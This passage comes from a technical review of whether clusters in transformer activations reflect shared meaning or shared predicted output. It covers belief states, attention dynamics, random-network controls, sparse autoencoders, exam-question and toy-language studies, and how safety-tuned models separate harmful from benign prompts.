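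Removing all the differences between group averages is equivalent to centring each group separately. As in any small centred sample, the average cosine within a group of size $k$ is then about $-1/(k-1)$. For the question set, D and S together contain about 14 directions, enough to hold all the differences between its 14 groups. The effect should be weakest in that set, where the groups have 16 members, and stronger in the other two, where they have 8 and 4. All three exceptions to the reversal occurred in the question set. One could test this explanation by finding D and S from half the prompts in each group and measuring the cosines in the other half. If the explanation is right, the reversal should mostly disappear there.

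The prompts also make it hard to tell whether clusters reflect shared meaning or shared predictions. Each question, such as "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", appears in 16 wordings that have the same meaning and the same correct answer. Comparing different questions with the same answer could separate the two explanations, since 11 of the 14 questions have a yes/no or true/false answer. If clusters reflect only the predicted next token, an arithmetic question and a geography question that are both answered "Yes" should fall into the same cluster. Guda grouped the prompts by question, not by answer, so the reported scores don't show whether this happens.

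Of the other two sets, one contains story openings grouped by themes such as grief or a decision, and the other contains a mixture of languages, code and mathematics. A Spanish sentence and a Python function differ in meaning, vocabulary and likely next tokens all at once.

The best evidence that the predicted token's row matters comes from a comparison with groups of directions ordered only by variance. Guda measured how close each prompt's nearest neighbours were, relative to the average distance between prompts. Neighbours were closest in D and farthest in F. The variance-only version reproduced about 80% of this difference on the questions, 71% on the story openings and 46% on the most varied prompts. However, it also divided the directions into groups differently, so the predicted token's row may not explain the rest of the difference. Guda acknowledges not having tried another token's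 row, or a random direction, in its place. Without that test, the study shows that related prompts cluster along the main directions of variation, but not that the clusters are organised around the prediction.

### Why behaviour must cover more than one token

Some information in an activation affects later tokens more than the next one. While ten models continued the story openings, Guda also rotated D or S within its own directions at every step, about 70% of the way through the layers. Rotating D changed the first generated token for 64% of the prompts, while rotating S changed it for 28%. On average, the output first changed about 4.5 tokens later with S than with D. Rotating D also changed the kind of response more often, for example from a story to advice about writing one. D usually varies more than S, so rotating it may simply cause a larger disturbance that shows up sooner. Still,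 many S rotations left the next token intact but changed what followed.

An example shows why a model might keep such information. Suppose a text consists of blocks of three digits. The first two digits are random zeros and ones, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After the first digit, the possibilities are:

| First digit | Next digit | Next two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 00 or 11 |
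| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 01 or 10 |

The two contexts have the same next-token distribution, but no two-digit continuation can follow both. A predictor that treated them as the same would get the next digit's probabilities right but could not predict the third digit.

The theory of belief states makes this precise. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, after reading the text so far, would assign to the hidden states of the process producing it. In the example, the hidden state includes the position in the block and the digits that still matter. Two contexts with the same belief state have the same probabilities for every possible continuation, but contexts can have the same next-token probabilities without sharing a belief state.

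In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes, then used linear maps to predict the belief states from the activations. The maps recovered the arrangement of the belief states, including distinctions that don't affect the next token. The last layer's activations were enough for some processes, but others required activations from several layers.

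This is consistent with the derivation at the start of this section, in which equal next-token distributions force equal final activations, because that derivation needs more tokens than dimensions and these small models have fewer. With only two tokens, the centred unembedding has rank one, so the last layer can keep contexts apart in every other dimension without affecting the prediction. A large language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its last layer can do this mainly along directions that have little effect on the prediction.

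Earlier layers can still represent the contexts differently, and the architecture can make this useful. When a transformer processes a later token, attention in each layer reads the activations of earlier tokens from before that layer, so no later token reads the output of the last layer. An activation in the middle of the network can therefore help predict many later tokens, while the final one affects only the next prediction. But the model doesn't have to store the information in advance. In the example, it could use attention to retrieve the first digit when it processes the second.

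Guda links belief states to changes in F during generation. The stable part of F might hold the accumulated context, and the changing part the update for each new token. In ten models, replacing F at each step with its value from the previous step changed the output for every prompt by the second generated token. But F makes up most of the activation's dimensions, so the replacement mostly gives the model the previous token's activation. Almost any theory would predict a changed output, so the result only weakly supports the link to belief states.

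If middle-layer activations contain information about later tokens, a test of the shared-behaviour reading should compare the probabilities of whole continuations. This is stricter than comparing next-token distributions, because two contexts can have the same next-token distribution but differ in the probabilities of later tokens.

The two "Paris" prompts from the beginning of the report have different longer continuations, so the stricter version predicts that their middle-layer activations stay apart. The shared-meaning reading predicts the same, so this pair no longer distinguishes the two views. The breakfast prompts from the beginning still do, because they mean the same but no later text can make their continuations identical.

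Comparing exact continuations is too strict for some behaviours. One refusal may begin "I can't" and another "Sorry", so their first tokens differ although both are refusals. An analyst has to count such continuations as equivalent before asking whether refusals cluster. How broadly the analyst defines equivalence matters. If continuations about the same topic counted as equivalent, the breakfast prompts would also be grouped together, and the two readings would then make the same predictions for both pairs.

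## The view that clusters come from the architecture, the data or the method

Clusters can appear in activations for reasons that have little to do with meaning or prediction. Attention may draw tokens together whatever the text is about, the text may contain groupings that the model never uses, and a clustering algorithm may divide points that have no natural groups.

### Attention as particles on a sphere

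The case for the architecture starts from a mathematical model. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a single prompt as particles on the unit sphere and a transformer's layers as steps in time. Token $i$ sits at the unit vector $x_i$ and moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}\right), \qquad P_x(y) = y - (x\cdot y)\,x .$$

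The fraction is attention, an average of all the tokens that gives more weight to those close to $x_i$. The number $\beta$ sets how much more weight they get. $P$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves.

Suppose one token has a cosine of 0.8 with a nearby token and 0 with a distant one. With $\beta = 1$, the nearby token pulls it only 1.3 times as hard as the distant one, so all the tokens drift together. With $\beta = 5$, the nearby token pulls 33 times as hard, so close tokens merge long before distant ones move much.

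This attraction steadily raises a quantity called the interaction energy. For $n$ tokens it is

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j} .$$

The energy is highest when all the tokens are at the same point. For example, with two tokens and $\beta = 1$, it is 0.93 when they are at right angles and 1.36 when they coincide.

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys what mathematicians have since proved about this model. In three or more dimensions, for any $\beta \geq 0$ and almost every starting arrangement, all tokens eventually converge to a single point. When $\beta$ is large, this takes an extremely long time. Tokens that start in well-separated groups contract into tight clusters within a time proportional to $\beta$. The clusters then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$, before merging in pairs, closest first. A real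 model has only a few dozen layers, so it might stop while the clusters are still separate.

Rigollet also points out that attention in the idealised model follows the same equation as a version of mean shift, a clustering algorithm that moves each point towards a nearby dense region.

The model leaves out a great deal of a real transformer:

- The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so tokens attract one another according to their plain cosine.
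- There is one attention head and no MLP.
- Every layer applies the same update.
- Normalisation returns each token to the sphere after every step, as in the post-norm design, and has no gain.
- Every token attends to every other, whereas GPT-style models let a token attend only to itself and earlier ones.

Reversing the sign of the value matrix makes the tokens repel one another. An earlier paper by the same team, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), shows that the shape the tokens converge towards depends on the matrix's eigenvalues.

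The placement of normalisation changes how fast tokens cluster. Rigollet shows that under pre-norm each token's turning rate is divided by its norm, which matches the earlier result that updates turn a longer residual-stream vector less. If all pairs of tokens have the same cosine $\rho$, the gap $1 - \rho$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ under post-norm but only like $1/t^2$ under pre-norm. Ignoring constant factors, the gap at $t = 5$ is about 0.00005 under post-norm and 0.04 under pre-norm.

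Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge, a Google model that applies the same layer repeatedly. By the 24th pass, where the model normally stops, the cosines between the paragraph's tokens had concentrated near 1. They concentrated further when the team continued to 48 passes.

Tokens attend only to tokens in the same prompt, so this mechanism can't pull together the last tokens of two medical prompts. Clusters found across many prompts, such as Rumbelow's regions, need another explanation.

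The mechanism could still distort the clusters if the dataset includes many tokens from each document. If the tokens of each document draw together, the algorithm will tend to find one cluster per document, and a person who reads a cluster's examples will see a shared topic. Song and Zhong found higher cosines within documents than between them, which suggests that the risk is real. Counting the documents represented in each cluster would reveal the problem, and taking only one token from each document would avoid it.

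### Trained and untrained models

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, tests the theory on GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT. It uses eight real texts, including part of the *Iliad* and some Python code, with a long string of full stops as a control. For each layer, it reports the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. It also tests two models with random weights.

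| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | trained | reaches 87–97% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | trained | about 1–16% |
| GPT-2 Large | random | levels off at about 75% |
| ALBERT Base, its normal 12 passes | trained | about 0% |
| ALBERT Base, up to 48 passes | trained | about 100% |
| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 passes | trained | below 30% |
| ALBERT Base | random | 100% by about the third pass |

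The post concludes that the architecture makes tokens collapse and that training slows this down. The two direct comparisons support this, since random weights gave a much higher share than trained ones in both GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base. The interaction energy also generally rose at every layer with random weights, as the theory predicts, but fell at some layers in every trained run.

Training may have a different effect in other models. Trained GPT-2 Small has a higher share than GPT-2 Large with random weights. The post does not include GPT-2 Small with random weights, so training could have raised the cosines in that model.

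Attention may not be the cause of the collapse in the random models either, because they contain MLPs, which the theory omits. An MLP with random weights also makes different inputs more alike. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two inputs at right angles produce outputs with a cosine of about $1/\pi = 0.32$, because the values in the middle of the MLP are never negative and so have a positive average that all inputs share. GPT-2 and ALBERT use GELU, a smoother function with a weaker effect of the same kind. ALBERT applies the same MLP at every pass, so these shared parts can build up in one direction, which may help explain why it collapses so fast. Running the random models without attention, and then without the MLPs, would show how much each contributes.

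### High cosines without clusters

A high share of token pairs can have a cosine above 0.9 without the tokens forming clusters. Suppose all the tokens start at right angles to one another, as random tokens in thousands of dimensions nearly do. In Rigollet's equations, every pair then has the same cosine $\rho$ at each moment, and $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. The share of pairs above 0.9 jumps from 0 to 100% when $\rho$ passes 0.9, yet the tokens never form separate groups.

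By the offset formula, this uniform rise means that the shared offset grows. The collapse in the theory and the anisotropy measured in real models can therefore be the same geometric fact, even if their causes differ.

*Part 1* does not centre the activations before computing these cosines, so an offset could produce the values it reports. An offset is the most likely explanation for GPT-2 Small, because the near-1 cosines that Ethayarajh measured in its last layer included words from unrelated sentences, which can't have attended to each other. The post also reports the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations occupy, which falls to about 1.6 in GPT-2 Small. But it computes the rank from raw activations, so a large offset or a single token with massive values would also lower it.

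Subtracting a mean taken from other prompts could separate the two causes. This would remove any offset common to all text, so the cosines would drop if that offset had made them high. They would stay high if attention had drawn this prompt's tokens to a point that depends on the prompt.

The post's results with HDBSCAN are better evidence for separate groups. As an earlier example showed, an offset can shrink all cosine distances by the same factor, but this doesn't change HDBSCAN's clusters. According to *Part 1*, trained ALBERT settles into several groups that persist over many passes, while the random version forms many short-lived small clusters and then merges them into one. However, the minimum cluster size was two tokens, so in a prompt of about 500 tokens, some pairs will count as clusters by chance. The post's random-weight models don't show how many, because their activations are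 distributed so differently from those of the trained models.

### Structure that belongs to the text

Clusters may also come from the data. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that methods which study one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations instead of features that the model uses. An activation is a transformed input, and real text contains far more statistical structure than a finite model can learn to use. Much of this structure will still be visible in the activations.

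For example, suppose a toy model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has learned to output $x + y$. The dataset contains only pairs near (4, 0) and pairs near (0, 4). If the first activations are copies of the input, they form two tight clusters about 90° apart on the sphere, but the model treats both groups alike and outputs about 4 for each. The clusters are real, and an analyst could reproduce them with any seed, but they result from how the data was collected.

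Computation can also add structure that the model doesn't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe an MLP that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons of the form $\text{ReLU}(ax + b)$. The next matrix uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the one that gives $x^2$. The inputs 3 and −3 both lead to 9, but they can activate different neurons. Clustering the ten activations might then separate positive inputs from negative ones, although nothing later in the model distinguishes them.

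Several commenters on the post replied that changing a feature and watching the output can show whether the model uses it. The authors accepted that this gives some evidence but doubted that it could distinguish a true feature from a direction merely close to one. They also argued that anyone who needs the model's later computations to find its features has conceded that the activations alone are not enough. Another commenter thought that a readable description is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. The authors agreed that their argument doesn't prove the approach hopeless, which is why the title has "may be".

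How serious the objection is for clusters depends on the claim. A cluster of legal texts can be a good detector of legal texts whether or not the model uses the grouping. The objection applies when someone concludes that the model represents "legal text" as a category, or expects the cluster to predict what the model will do. It also weakens a common argument for taking a cluster seriously, that it persists from layer to layer, because an MLP that only rotates its input preserves any structure in the data, as another commenter observed and the authors confirmed.

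### Readable features in random networks

The most direct way to test how much structure comes from training is to compare trained models with random ones. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of them. One version had the weights from before training. In two others, the trained weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the embedding and unembedding matrices.

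They scored the SAE features automatically with a language model, which read examples where a feature was active, wrote an explanation, and used it to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it occurred, so that two occurrences of "in" had unrelated vectors. The scores fell to about chance. Evidently, a random network can produce readable features without training, as long as the same word always enters as the same vector.

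Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, this number rose in later layers, as it would if features became more abstract. In the random models, only one or a few tokens activated each feature at every depth. The scoring method did not detect this difference. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, the results are valid, but the automatic scoring explains part of them.

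Heap and colleagues cite other results that fit this account. An earlier study of one-layer transformers found clearly lower scores when the weights were random. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because single words are rare and already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to any rare symbol in the input.

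In an untrained model with random weights, all occurrences of "in" start from the same embedding, so their activations should stay fairly close, and k-means would probably find single-word clusters that a judge would call coherent. The 97% success rate in the k-means study of Qwen2.5-7B is therefore hard to interpret without running the same test on an untrained model. Clusters that separate uses of "in" after a verb from uses in medical text are less likely to appear in an untrained model, though attention in such a model also mixes in some context.

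Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but froze some parts at their random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random vector. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

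They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of them much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and have readable features while missing most of the directions that generated the data.

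Clustering has no exact counterpart to a frozen SAE, but Rumbelow's AxBench results include a close one. A set of exemplars, which resembles a well-spread random sample of real activations, achieved about three-quarters of the region means' improvement over guessing. That much of the improvement therefore requires only many real activations and labelled texts for choosing the best activation, while the rest comes from averaging over each region.

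### Curves and trees in pieces

Some activations vary continuously, and a clustering algorithm will cut the continuum into segments. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, k-means with $k = 4$ divides the circle into four 90-degree arcs. Two activations one degree apart can then have different labels, and two that are 89 degrees apart can have the same one. Starting the algorithm from different centres rotates all four boundaries.

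Researchers call such curves and surfaces representation manifolds. The position of a token in GPT-2 is a clear case, since Song and Zhong's position means trace a smooth curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that SAEs cut this curve up, with separate features for separate stretches of it. They also describe a hypothetical curve for which an SAE learns 500 features, each active on a tiny segment, while the model works with 100 directions and treats some stretches of the curve much more finely than others. The SAE's segments then match neither the smooth curve nor the model's own divisions. (The belief states in the previous section can form continuous shapes too.)

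Activations can form both clusters and a manifold. The seven weekday clusters form a circle, so a list of seven labels is accurate but leaves out that Sunday is next to Monday.

Varying the threshold in leader clustering helps to distinguish continuous curves and surfaces from well-separated clusters. Halving the distance threshold roughly doubles the number of regions on a curve and multiplies it by about $2^m$ on an $m$-dimensional surface. With well-separated clusters, the number stays constant over a range of thresholds. Rumbelow's two counts for Gemma-2-2B-it show rapid growth, but two thresholds aren't enough to tell whether there is a plateau between them.

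Hierarchical structure causes a similar problem. If activations divide into living things and objects, then into animals and plants, then into species, a flat clustering captures only one level of the hierarchy. Choosing a different number of clusters $k$ gives different clusters, and no single set is the correct one.

One can test whether distances are tree-like by taking four points at a time. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For example, if cat and dog are 2 apart, oak and pine are 2 apart, and every animal is 4 from every plant, the sums are 4, 8 and 8, so these distances fit a tree. Half the difference between the two largest sums is the hyperbolicity $\delta$, which is 0 for a perfect tree.

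*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the prompt tokens of ten models, dividing $\delta$ by the largest distance in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports medians of 0.995 to 0.996 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.68 in the last layer, and it concludes that final layers are much more tree-like.

These numbers can't come from the formula in the paper. By the triangle inequality, $\delta$ divided by the largest distance never exceeds 0.5. For the Euclidean distances that Yang and colleagues say they used, the limit is about 0.29, which the four corners of a square reach. Doubling the measure, as some definitions do, raises that limit only to 0.59. The pattern in the middle layers is also puzzling, because a first token with a massive norm would set the largest distance there, which should push the measure towards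 0, not 1. Until someone recomputes the values, the study is weak evidence about where trees appear.

Even a correct calculation of $\delta$ would need a baseline. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are all about 1.41 apart on the unit sphere, so the three sums are nearly equal and $\delta$ is close to 0. Such points fit a tree in which every branch starts from one centre, so a low $\delta$ alone doesn't indicate a hierarchy.

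### Controls

Different controls address different worries:

| Control | What the analyst changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | the weights | clusters due to the architecture and repeated words |
| Text-only clustering | words or letter sequences replace the activations | groupings already obvious in the text |
| Shuffled labels | which texts carry which label | matches found by searching many clusters |
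| Matched random data | random points replace the activations | effects of the offset and of uneven variation |
| New seeds, orders and samples | the run or the texts | accidents of one run |

An untrained model is most informative when tested in two versions, one fully random and one that keeps the trained embeddings. Words with similar embeddings may still cluster in the second version, so comparing the two shows how much of a cluster comes from the embeddings. The random weights should have the same scale as the trained ones, because scale affects how much context each layer mixes in. A cluster that also appears in an untrained model isn't evidence of anything the model learned, though the trained model may still use it, for instance if it relies constantly on word identity.

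In text-only clustering, the analyst groups the same texts by their words and compares the result with the activation clusters. Rumbelow's harmful prompts pass this test, but the high bag-of-words score on AxBench suggests that many other concepts would fail it. Using a powerful text-embedding model would limit the test by bringing learned meanings back into the comparison.

A comparison with shuffled labels matters whenever someone picks the best of many clusters, because the best one can score well by chance. For an AxBench concept with 72 training texts that contain it and 72 that do not, a single region's AUROC under random labels has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around 0.5. The best of 5,796 independent regions would then reach about 0.68 by chance. Scoring the chosen region on AxBench's separate test texts removes this advantage. If someone invents a label after reading a cluster's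 examples, a second person needs to try applying it to new members and near misses to provide similar protection.

To make matched random data, the analyst draws points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations, then centres, normalises and clusters them in the same way. These points have the same offset and uneven variation as the activations but form a single cloud. If the real clusters are no tighter or better separated than the random ones, the algorithm has probably divided a continuum. The comparison should use activations that played no part in forming the clusters, because with thousands of dimensions and few points, even random data can look well separated along the line between two centroids.

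Stability is the easiest control for an uninformative cluster to pass. Tokens at the start of a sequence that have massive activations form almost the same tight cluster with every seed, order and sample. They also differ clearly from matched random data, and they may depend on training. The analyst can exclude them only by checking which tokens are in the cluster.

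## Where shared meaning and shared behaviour come apart

Most clusters fit both readings, because passages with similar meanings usually have similar continuations in ordinary text. The breakfast and "Paris" prompts separate meaning from continuation on a small scale, and researchers have done so on a larger scale with exam questions, artificial languages and harmful requests.

### Four kinds of pairs

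Two prompts can have the same meaning or different meanings, and they can lead to the same output or different outputs. This gives four kinds of pairs:

| | Same output | Different output |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" | "For breakfast she ate a" and "For breakfast she ate an" |
| Different meaning | "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The name of the Trojan prince who carried off Helen was" | "The capital of France is" and "For breakfast she ate a" |

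Suppose that a fraction $w$ of each activation's squared length encodes the input's meaning and the rest encodes the coming output. If different meanings are perpendicular to each other, and different outputs are too, the cosine between two activations is

$$\cos\theta = w\,[\text{same meaning}] + (1-w)\,[\text{same output}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the pair shares that property and 0 if it doesn't. With $w = 0.75$, the breakfast prompts have a cosine of 0.75 and the "Paris" prompts 0.25. But pairs that share both properties have a cosine of 1, and pairs that share neither have a cosine of 0, whatever $w$ is. Ordinary text consists mostly of such pairs, so it reveals almost nothing about $w$.

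Neither reading has to be right everywhere, because $w$ can vary with the layer, the token and the stage of training.

Shared wording complicates the design because the breakfast prompts have the same meaning but also share every word except the last. The last word strongly affects early activations. A fair comparison needs pairs of each kind that share about the same number of words and end in the same token.

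### From subject to answer across the layers

Multiple-choice exams contain all four kinds of pairs. An anatomy question and a physics question can both have the answer B, and two anatomy questions can have different answers. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects with four options per question.

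The researchers recorded the last prompt token's activation after the normalisation step at the start of each layer, so they studied the normalised copies that attention reads, not the residual stream itself. Their algorithm finds peaks in the density of points and merges peaks that could be chance fluctuations, so they didn't have to choose the number of clusters. They compared the clusters with groupings by subject and by answer using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one.

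In early layers, the clusters matched the subjects. When each prompt began with five solved examples, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B drew more than 80% of their members from a single subject. Clusters for related subjects, such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, were also close together. Around the middle of the network, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20. In models fine-tuned on such questions, four or five large clusters then formed, each usually dominated by one answer letter.

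| Model | Match with subjects (early layers, five examples) | Match with answers (later layers, fine-tuned) | Match with answers if clusters followed the model's choices exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The last column shows why the low scores for answers are better than they look. The index appears to use the correct letters, which the model doesn't always choose. If a model is right with probability $a$ and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three letters, a perfect clustering by its own choices scores

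$$\frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2/3 - 1/4}{3/4}.$$

The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B is right 65% of the time, so the score could reach only about 0.28. The measured values are near these limits, which suggests that the later clusters closely match the models' choices.

The match with subjects depends heavily on the solved examples. Without them, it stayed below 0.27. MMLU supplies five solved examples for each subject. If each prompt used the examples for its own subject, as is usual, all the prompts on a subject contained the same five questions. Their activations may have been close because the prompts shared most of their text. Using examples from another subject would test this.

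How well the clusters match the answers depends on fine-tuning, at least in the smaller models. With five examples and no fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B was about as accurate as the fine-tuned version, but its later clusters scored below 0.05. A model can therefore choose the same letter for many questions without forming a cluster for that letter. Doimo and colleagues suggest that when a model is uncertain, its activations lie near the boundaries between answers and blur the groups. Llama-3-70B, which is more accurate, scored 0.35 to 0.40 with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

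Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, followed the prediction itself through eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear map with an offset to convert the activation into a form that the model's final normalisation and unembedding can use. They then checked how often the most probable token matched the one the model finally preferred, with the trained map and without it. The results suggest three phases:

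| Phase | Average share of layers | What happens | Match with the trained map | Match without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | candidates for the next token appear | rises from 20% to 35% | about 1% |
| 2 | 59% | one candidate pulls ahead | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| 3 | 21% | the preferred token takes the form that the unembedding uses | keeps rising | 30–50% |

Both studies find that the output shapes the activations most strongly in later layers, but the changes they report occur at different depths. Doimo and colleagues found one sharp change about halfway through the network, while Lombardo and colleagues' three phases meet at about 20% and 79% of the depth. The studies used different texts and measures, and Lombardo and colleagues did not cluster the activations, so the boundaries needn't coincide.

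A high $w$ could also reconcile the studies' results for the early layers, where clusters follow the subject but a trained map can already recover the final token at a fifth of positions. With $w = 0.9$, two activations with the same meaning have a cosine of at least 0.9, while two that share only an output have a cosine of 0.1. Neighbours therefore share a meaning, but a trained map can still recover the output from the remaining tenth of the squared length.

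Some of this early information may come from the current word alone, as when "States" follows "United". The evidence for the three phases is correlational, so it doesn't show that the model uses the information the map finds.

### From shared attributes to labels during training

Activations can also shift from grouping by meaning to grouping by output during training. Once neural collapse is complete, last-layer activations group only by output label. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the stage before this in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small transformers and three artificial languages.

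In the simplest language, each input consists of a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The model has to predict a single label for the colour and shape, here "red-circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, which the model receives as eight unrelated tokens.

After 30 passes through the 800 examples, the largest model's last-layer activations tended to be closer together for inputs that shared more attributes. By 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, and the activations had moved towards a pattern in which only inputs with the same label are close.

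Two inputs with the same label always share both attributes, so grouping by label can look like grouping by meaning. In this language, a similarity pattern based only on labels correlates at 0.71 with one that counts shared attributes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. If labels alone determined the activations, a red circle would be no closer to a red square than to a blue square. Early in training, pairs that shared an attribute were closer than pairs that didn't, but this difference later shrank. The other two languages, which have simple grammars, showed the same rise and fall, though grouping by meaning faded less in the one with nested phrases.

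*Structure Before Collapse* explains the early stage with a model that adds up one vector for each feature of the input and projects the sum onto the unit sphere. All red inputs use the same vector for red, so a training step on a red circle also moves every red square. For the colour-and-shape language, the theory gives the following cosines, leaving aside the small effect of the unique numbers:

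| Pair | Shared attributes | Cosine between their first updates | Cosine at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | both | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | colour | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue circle | shape | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue square | none | −0.71 | −0.14 |

The final stage requires the projection onto the sphere. Without it, this simple model keeps some grouping by shared attributes even at the end of training. The projection is part of the model, like LayerNorm, rather than a step added later for analysis.

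The test on different labels doesn't fully separate meaning from behaviour, because it uses the correct labels instead of the model's predictions. Early in training, a model may have learned the colours but still confuse the shapes. It would then predict similar next-token distributions for all red inputs, so their last-layer activations could be close because the predictions are similar. Comparing the activations with the model's predicted probabilities at the same stage would show whether this is the reason.

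The languages also have no counterpart to the "Paris" prompts, because inputs with the same label always share the attributes that determine it. The experiments therefore can't show whether a shared output brings together inputs that have nothing else in common.

Real language models may never reach the late stage. They usually see each text only once or a few times, while these small models saw the same examples 10,000 times. The paper leaves open what happens when every example is new.

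Measurements at other layers complicate the results from the exam questions. Grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, as expected, but in the two languages with grammars, the upper layers often showed strong grouping by both shared attributes and label.

### Harmful requests that a model answers

Safety-trained models allow a test with real text, because they answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Rumbelow applied Exemplar Partitioning to 1,176 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and 1,176 benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Each activation came from the last token of a prompt in chat format. A region counted as wholly harmful if it contained only harmful prompts.

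Before instruction tuning, 2% to 23% of the harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2B fell into regions containing only harmful prompts, depending on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 23% to 53% at layers 10 to 14 and 18% at the last layer. After tuning, nearly all the harmful prompts fell into such regions at each model's best-separated layer.

Small regions are more likely than large ones to contain only one kind of prompt, so an increase in the number of regions could produce the same result. Rumbelow therefore compared layers with similar numbers of regions:

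| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 23% (49 regions) | 54% (57 regions) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% (59 regions) | 87% (65 regions) |

So the number of regions can't explain the whole increase. Vocabulary can't explain the separation either, since k-means clustering of the prompts by their words and word pairs placed only 27% of the harmful prompts in clusters with no harmless ones.

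The two kinds of prompts may still differ in style, because they come from different collections. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, compared harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts at 39 stages of Olmo 3 7B's training. A single direction separated them with an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of training. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Superficial differences between collections can therefore make harmful prompts easy to detect long before a model has learned what harm is.

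Almost all the harmful prompts that the tuned models answered fell into regions containing only harmful prompts (32 of 34 for Gemma and 75 of 78 for Llama). If the regions grouped prompts by the model's response, these prompts should have shared regions with benign ones. So at this token and this resolution, the regions follow the kind of request much more closely than the response.

The response may still have some influence. Llama's score of 100% is rounded, so at most five of the 1,176 harmful prompts fell outside the wholly harmful regions. If the counts come from the same layer, Llama answered at least three of them, although it answered only 7% of the harmful prompts overall.

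Answered prompts may also concentrate in certain harmful regions. Llama refused every prompt in 52 of its 91 wholly harmful regions. If its 75 answered prompts were spread randomly over equal-sized regions, about 39 regions would contain none. The difference is only weak evidence of concentration, because unequal region sizes would raise the expected number. It could also mean that Llama answers harmful requests on some topics more often than on others.

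### Why the token position matters

Rumbelow's test included harmful prompts that the models answered, but it did not examine harmless ones that they refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether models represent harm as something distinct from refusal, and they used both kinds of mismatch. They first formed one cluster from refused harmful prompts and another from answered harmless prompts. Then they checked which cluster was closer to each mismatched prompt, at two token positions:

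| Prompt | Closer cluster at the last token of the instruction | Closer cluster at the last token of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

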